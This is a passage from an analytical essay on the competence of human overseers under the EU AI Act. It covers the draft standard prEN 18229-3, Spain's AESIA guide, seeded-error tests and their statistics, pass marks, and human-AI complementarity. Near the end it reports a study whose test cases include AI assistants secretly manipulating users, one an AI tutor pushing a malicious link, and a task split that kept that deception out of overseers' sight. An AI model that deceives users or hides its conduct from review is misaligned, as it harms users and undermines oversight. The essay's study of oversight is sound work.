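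A European version of the Allegheny tool might fall outside the high-risk category, in which case Article 26(2) would not require its overseers to be competent. Annex III does not mention child protection. Point 5 covers systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance and services. An investigation can lead to services for a family, but the screener is not deciding whether the family is eligible for them.

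Some of these tools might not count as AI under the Act, whose definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. The bail algorithm, for example, adds up points for characteristics such as prior arrests. The evidence is still relevant to systems that clearly meet the definition, because a judge who sees a score faces the same decision however the software calculated it. But the tutoring experiment suggests that a newer system that also wrote a persuasive explanation might be harder to overrule.

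### Expertise or access to the facts

The Allegheny screeners may have compensated for wrong scores because they were skilled at assessing danger to children or because they could see records that the model had misread. Every screener had access to those records, and the study did not compare experienced screeners with new ones, so access to the full file might have mattered more than skill.

The bail study separates the two a little better. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that contained the algorithm's inputs and some other facts. They all received the same kind of report, but only a few made better decisions than the algorithm, so access to more facts was not enough.

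Skill may also not have been enough without facts that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues modelled how the judges would have decided from the algorithm's inputs alone, and found that both the better and the weaker judges would have done slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges seem to have been better largely because they knew which of the additional facts mattered. If the court had removed those facts from the report, it would probably have lost most of the benefit of having good judges.

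For a deployer, this means an expert who sees only what the system has already processed may add little. The exception is a fault like the one in Allegheny, where the system misreads its data and a person can check the original. Neither study measured AI literacy, so neither shows whether it would have helped. An agency could test the effects of skill and access separately by giving old reports with known faults to experienced and new screeners. Half of each group would see the full file, and the other half would see only the score and the model's inputs.

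## Draft standards, official guidance and tests of an overseer's competence

An agency that tested its call screeners on old reports with known faults would still have to decide how many faults they needed to catch, because the AI Act gives no figure. Technical standards and official guidelines are supposed to supply such details, but most are unfinished. The main standard on human oversight is also written for providers, although deployers choose the overseers.

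### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations made up of national bodies such as Germany's DIN, are responsible for drafting those for the AI Act. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, after which authorities presume that a system built to it meets those requirements. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

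Article 40 of the Act applies this presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but the deployer's duties in Article 26 are in a different part of the Act. Even a finished standard on human oversight would therefore not create a presumption that a bank's loan officers are competent.

The first standard of this kind published in the Official Journal covers providers' quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced its publication on 19 October 2026.

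### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, began as part of a single draft that also covered logging and transparency. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 version of Part 1, covers only logging. DIN published Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Part 3 may be close to completion. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to let key AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry vote is positive. The result of the enquiry on Part 3 does not seem to be public yet, and prEN 18229-3 still appears to be a draft.

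Only its headings are freely available, in the contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells the full text for €105.20 or more. In November, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how EU AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The headings follow Article 14 closely. There are clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, on bringing a system to a safe state, and on three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. Three headings bear directly on competence:

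- "Training material for designated persons", meaning the people who will oversee the system.
- "Testing for automation bias".
- "Manual reviewer competency requirements", which applies only to remote biometric identification.

The heading doesn't specify who has to do the testing. Since the standard addresses providers, it probably means that a provider tests its interface on some typical users. That could show whether the design encourages people to accept wrong outputs, but not whether a particular hospital's radiologists accept them. The clauses also can't be very detailed. The one on reviewers' competence and the next chapter both start on page 26, so everything the draft requires of a face reviewer fits on less than a page.

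The draft standard sets competence requirements for people who compare faces but none for people who check diagnoses or loans, probably because of how the Act divides its duties. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Article 14 binds those organisations, and it mentions competence only in paragraph 5, on the two people who must confirm a biometric match. For all other systems, Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseer's competence. A standard on Article 14 therefore had to cover competence in biometrics but could omit it elsewhere.

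Competence requirements for other overseers could still come in through the instructions for use. In February 2026, when the three parts were still one draft, *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technology association VDE, listed competency requirements for the deployer's designated people among the things that instructions would have to contain. The current draft has a clause on instructions for use, but its heading does not show whether this requirement remains. If it does, it would matter because deployers must follow the instructions. For example, a provider could specify that overseers of its mammography system must read a certain number of mammograms a year, and a hospital that appointed someone who read fewer would be departing from the instructions. However, a provider has reasons to make the requirement too strict, which shifts the blame for accidents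 to the customer, or too lax, which makes the product easier to sell.

The international document ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is closer to what deployers need because it covers all types of organisation and the whole life of a system. It went to a twelve-week ballot in November 2025. It was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg. Following its guidance would not by itself give anyone a presumption of compliance with the Act.

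Standards bodies can define competence for a job. The European committee responsible for prEN 18229-3 has already published EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The Luxembourg sheet lists no similar standard for overseers, even though the Act requires overseers but not ethicists.

### Guidance from the Commission and from Spain

The European Commission had planned guidelines on Article 26 before the July 2026 amendment obliged it to issue them. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among those due in 2026. In May, its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still referred to them as future work, and they do not seem to have appeared since. They will probably be the most influential text on what "necessary competence" means, but they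 will not settle it. The May draft notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has gone further by publishing a guide to human oversight, developed from a pilot scheme with companies and last revised in December 2025. The guide is not binding either, and it predates the 2026 amendment, but it gives deployers practical advice and works through two invented cases, an insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments.

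AESIA comes fairly close to the domain reading. In its discussion of automation bias, it says that people who interact with a high-risk system must be "properly trained in the business process" because they evaluate the output and make the final decision. For the insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose using the patient's blood values, while technical staff keep the system running. AESIA also wants everyone involved to learn how the system was designed, how to use the monitoring interface and how the organisation governs the system. It recommends evaluating afterwards whether people have absorbed this training, and taking particular care when the provider changes the model or its data.

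AESIA generally recommends that a person validate every output of a high-risk system. It is wary of having someone review the system's actions only afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse. Its typical overseer is therefore what Baum and Laux call a gate, whereas they assign Article 14 oversight to the switch. A deployer that followed AESIA would need many people with domain expertise, because one of them would have to check each case.

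AESIA's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. In one example, the pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice, mark the dose as wrong and give the correct one. In the other, a proposed payment does not fit the family's income and needs, and an official must notice and correct it. Both errors are substantive, and correcting them takes more skill than flagging them. AESIA suggests that the provider build this mode and the deployer use it before launch and in training, but does not suggest how many errors to insert, how to count false alarms or what score an overseer should reach.

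### Checklists and experiments

Forced errors are one of several ways to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to full experiments.

A checklist turns the Act's requirements into items that an auditor can tick. Examples include whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias and has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are quick and cheap, which matters to small businesses without a compliance department. But an organisation can tick every item while its oversight achieves nothing. A passport office that sent its staff on one of the failed face-comparison courses could have ticked "adequate training" in good faith. Adding items would not solve this, because there would always be more to add, from the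 overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

An experiment directly measures how well overseers perform. They work with the system for a set period, and researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and replace bad decisions with good ones. A more ambitious version compares several interfaces or ways of organising the work. Such studies need people who can design and analyse them, and Langer and colleagues think reliable conclusions will often take more than one study. The findings may not apply to another hospital or system, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests, for example whether to do so after an update or when new staff arrive.

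They suggest combining the two by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. That is sensible for stop buttons and documentation, but less so for competence, because the checklist may give a clear but wrong answer, as it would have for the failed courses. For overseers who judge individual outputs, at least a small test with seeded errors should probably be routine.

Some kinds of oversight are difficult to test. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. A tester who inserts an "unfair" shortlist must choose one definition, and a competent overseer who disagrees with that choice would fail the test.

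### How many seeded errors a test needs

A small test may say little about an individual. The experts who checked scores for teaching videos caught 44% of the seeded errors, so suppose that an overseer's true catch rate is also 44%. This is the share that the person would catch over a very large number of similar errors. In a test with *n* errors, luck alone will move the result up or down, and the usual 95% margin is

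$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

where *c* is the true catch rate. With 20 errors, this is 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 20), or about 0.22. The last column below shows how many outputs the overseer would have to review if 5% of them were wrong.

| Seeded errors | 95% margin | Likely test results | Outputs to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 22% to 66% | 400 |
| 100 | 10 points | 34% to 54% | 2,000 |
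| 380 | 5 points | 39% to 49% | 7,600 |

A test with only 20 errors to catch can pass a weak overseer or fail a strong one by chance. If the pass mark is 12, someone with a true catch rate of 44% will pass about 11% of the time, and someone with a true rate of 70% will fail about equally often. With 100 errors and a pass mark of 60, the weaker overseer would pass about once in a thousand attempts, and the stronger one would fail about once in a hundred.

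But reviewing 2,000 outputs at five minutes each takes 167 hours. The deployer could shorten the test to 200 outputs, or about 17 hours, by making half of them wrong. The overseer would soon notice how often the system fails, however, and become more suspicious than in ordinary work. A better solution is to spread the errors over several months. The deployer could also pool the results of ten overseers who each face 20 errors. If they were all equally good, the margin of error for the group's average would be about 7 points, which is precise enough to judge the process as a whole but not to choose between two people.

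The formula also treats all errors as equally hard to catch, but the same video experts caught 29% of the smaller errors and 55% of the largest. A deployer could therefore raise its overseers' scores by planting more obvious mistakes, without improving anyone's oversight. The fairest tests use errors that the system has actually made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them.

### What to measure besides the catch rate

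Measuring an overseer's false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs they wrongly flag, takes even more test material than measuring how many errors they catch. If the system is wrong in 5% of its outputs and an overseer catches 44% of the errors, the false-alarm rate must stay below about 2.3% for oversight to reduce the total number of errors. Flagging none of 100 correct outputs does not reliably show that an overseer meets this condition, because someone with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would get the same result about one time in twenty.

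Correct outputs are common in everyday work. AESIA recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. A second expert could review a sample of the cases where the two differ and judge how many of the overrides were mistakes, ideally without knowing which decision was the system's.

A test should also record what the overseer does after noticing an error, since the Estonian pupils often rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one. This matters for the doctor with the insulin pump, who has to supply the correct dose, but not for an overseer who only has to refer the case to someone else. Including a separate set of cases without any AI output would help to explain a poor result. If an overseer does well alone and badly with the system, more training in the subject is unlikely to fix the problem.

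### Who sets the pass mark

For now, deployers have to set the pass mark themselves. They could start from the break-even condition and add the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake. If an uncorrected error does *H* times as much damage as a spoiled output, oversight does more good than harm when

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e \times H}$$

If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the overseer of a system that is wrong 5% of the time needs a catch rate only 1.9 times the false-alarm rate, instead of the 19 times needed when the two are equally harmful. An overseer who catches 44% of the errors could meet that requirement while wrongly flagging up to 23% of the correct outputs. The same person could therefore be unfit to oversee one system but suitable for another with the same error rate, if missed errors do relatively more harm in the second.

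This is only a minimum, since a better candidate may be available. It also depends on a value judgement that the deployer may be badly placed to make. A bank that chooses *H* may give too little weight to wrongly refused loans, because the applicant bears most of the harm from them, while the bank bears much of the loss from bad loans. It may then accept overseers who rarely correct wrong refusals. A supervisory authority or professional body could choose *H* more impartially, perhaps separately for each use in Annex III. The Commission's guidelines could at least require deployers to write down their pass mark and their reasons for it before testing anyone. Langer and colleagues worry that, without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.

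### Overseers who know they are being tested

Tests can miss lapses of attention like the one suspected in the Polish doctors, because people try harder when they know they are being watched. Overseers may also expect planted errors and flag anything doubtful, which raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Overruling the system in a test has no consequences for them, while in real work they may have to explain it to a manager who wants the cases closed.

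AESIA advises against the obvious remedy, which is to hide planted errors in real work. It would allow them only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could become a real one. That is clearly right for an insulin pump. For slower decisions, the risk is manageable if the software holds back any planted output that the overseer approves. A bank could insert an invented applicant and never send the decision letter, so nobody would be harmed if the officer approved a wrong refusal. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that occasionally adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag.

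Staff would need to know that such tests take place, but not when. Knowing this need not distort the results. If overseers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, they can do well on the test only by paying attention all the time, which is what the deployer wants.

### When the system is better than its overseer

Every test of this kind depends on someone knowing which outputs are wrong, which is harder when the system is better at the task than the people checking it. An overseer who is worse at the task than the system could still be useful if they made different mistakes. Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone.

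*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining human and AI answers improves accuracy on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deceptive AI assistants. On 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote among members of the public was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. The best rule the researchers tried, based on how confident each side was, added 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

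They then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed another group its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Share of people answering correctly | Without help | With the model's two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

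So the assistance helped people mainly when the model was right, but oversight is needed most when it is wrong. The second result does not rule out a benefit, since the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7. There is also no sign that wrong advice made people perform worse on average, whereas it did in the mammography and aneurysm studies that included unaided readings.

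Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to overreliance, because participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But distrust would not have helped them much, since participants who rejected the suggestions in these cases were right 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one. Most apparently did not know enough to find the right answer, with or without the model. All were members of the public, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might do much better on the specialist questions. But GPT-5-mini is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so even experts may now face a larger gap between their own ability and the model's.

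On the questions about deceptive assistants, the model's confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Overseers who reviewed the least confident outputs first, as some of the grading workshop's participants wanted to, would have done no better on these questions than by picking outputs at random.

The results were more encouraging on those questions in which an assistant might be secretly trying to manipulate a user. People and the model scored about the same (83.3% and 81.7%), but people recognised social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the model recognised technical threats, such as suspicious links. An overseer can therefore be useful without outperforming the system overall, as long as they are good at spotting the mistakes it tends to make. This is another reason to test overseers on the system's real errors,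 since a general test of the task could reject the most useful person.

Such an overseer also needs to see the whole case. In another version of the experiment, the model split each question into smaller ones and asked people mainly about those it was unsure of. The final answers to the questions about deceptive assistants were all wrong. The model turned one conversation, in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening, so nobody had the chance to consider whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

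If a system outperforms every available expert, testing whether an overseer can catch its errors requires cases where the correct answer later became known. A hospital can reuse cases in which a biopsy proved the system wrong. Essay marks have no equivalent check, so the tester can only plant errors obvious enough for experts to agree on, and an overseer who catches those may still miss subtle ones.

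The break-even condition also becomes very strict. If a system is wrong once in 100 outputs and all mistakes are equally harmful, an overseer who catches 60% of its errors must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.6% of the correct outputs. Few people in any of the experiments came close. A deployer in this position might do better to have its experts check input data, audit samples and hear complaints, and let them reverse an output only when they have information the system lacked.

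### Teams of domain and AI specialists

One person rarely has both deep domain expertise and a thorough knowledge of the system, which seems to favour using a team. AESIA recommends a multidisciplinary structure that includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, but offers no evidence that such a team catches more wrong outputs than a good domain expert alone. Direct experiments on this seem to be lacking.

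The indirect evidence concerns groups of similar people. Teams of forensic face examiners outscored individual examiners, and in Xu and colleagues' study a majority vote was right more often than individual participants (49.9% against 43.5%). These results show that several opinions can be better than one, but not that combining different kinds of expertise helps.

Adding a second person can also make oversight worse. Suppose a loan expert catches 44% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct outputs, while an AI specialist catches 20% and wrongly flags 5%. If either can flag an output and they judge independently, together they catch about 55% of the errors but wrongly flag 14.5% of the correct outputs. The pair's catch rate is 3.8 times its false-alarm rate, compared with 4.4 times for the loan expert alone, so the pair could do more damage than the loan expert alone when the system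 is usually right.

The specialist would probably be more useful as an adviser to the loan expert, who can judge each case and would still decide it. Someone who has analysed the system's past errors can tell the expert that it is less reliable for self-employed applicants, and the expert can then examine those files more closely. The traffic light that helped the doctors in Lahore worked in much the same way, although the warnings came from other AI models.

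A deployer with enough staff could test this by using seeded errors to compare a domain expert alone, a domain expert with an AI specialist, and two domain experts. Without the two-expert pair, the deployer could not tell whether the mixed team did better because of the specialist's knowledge or just because two people had looked at each case.
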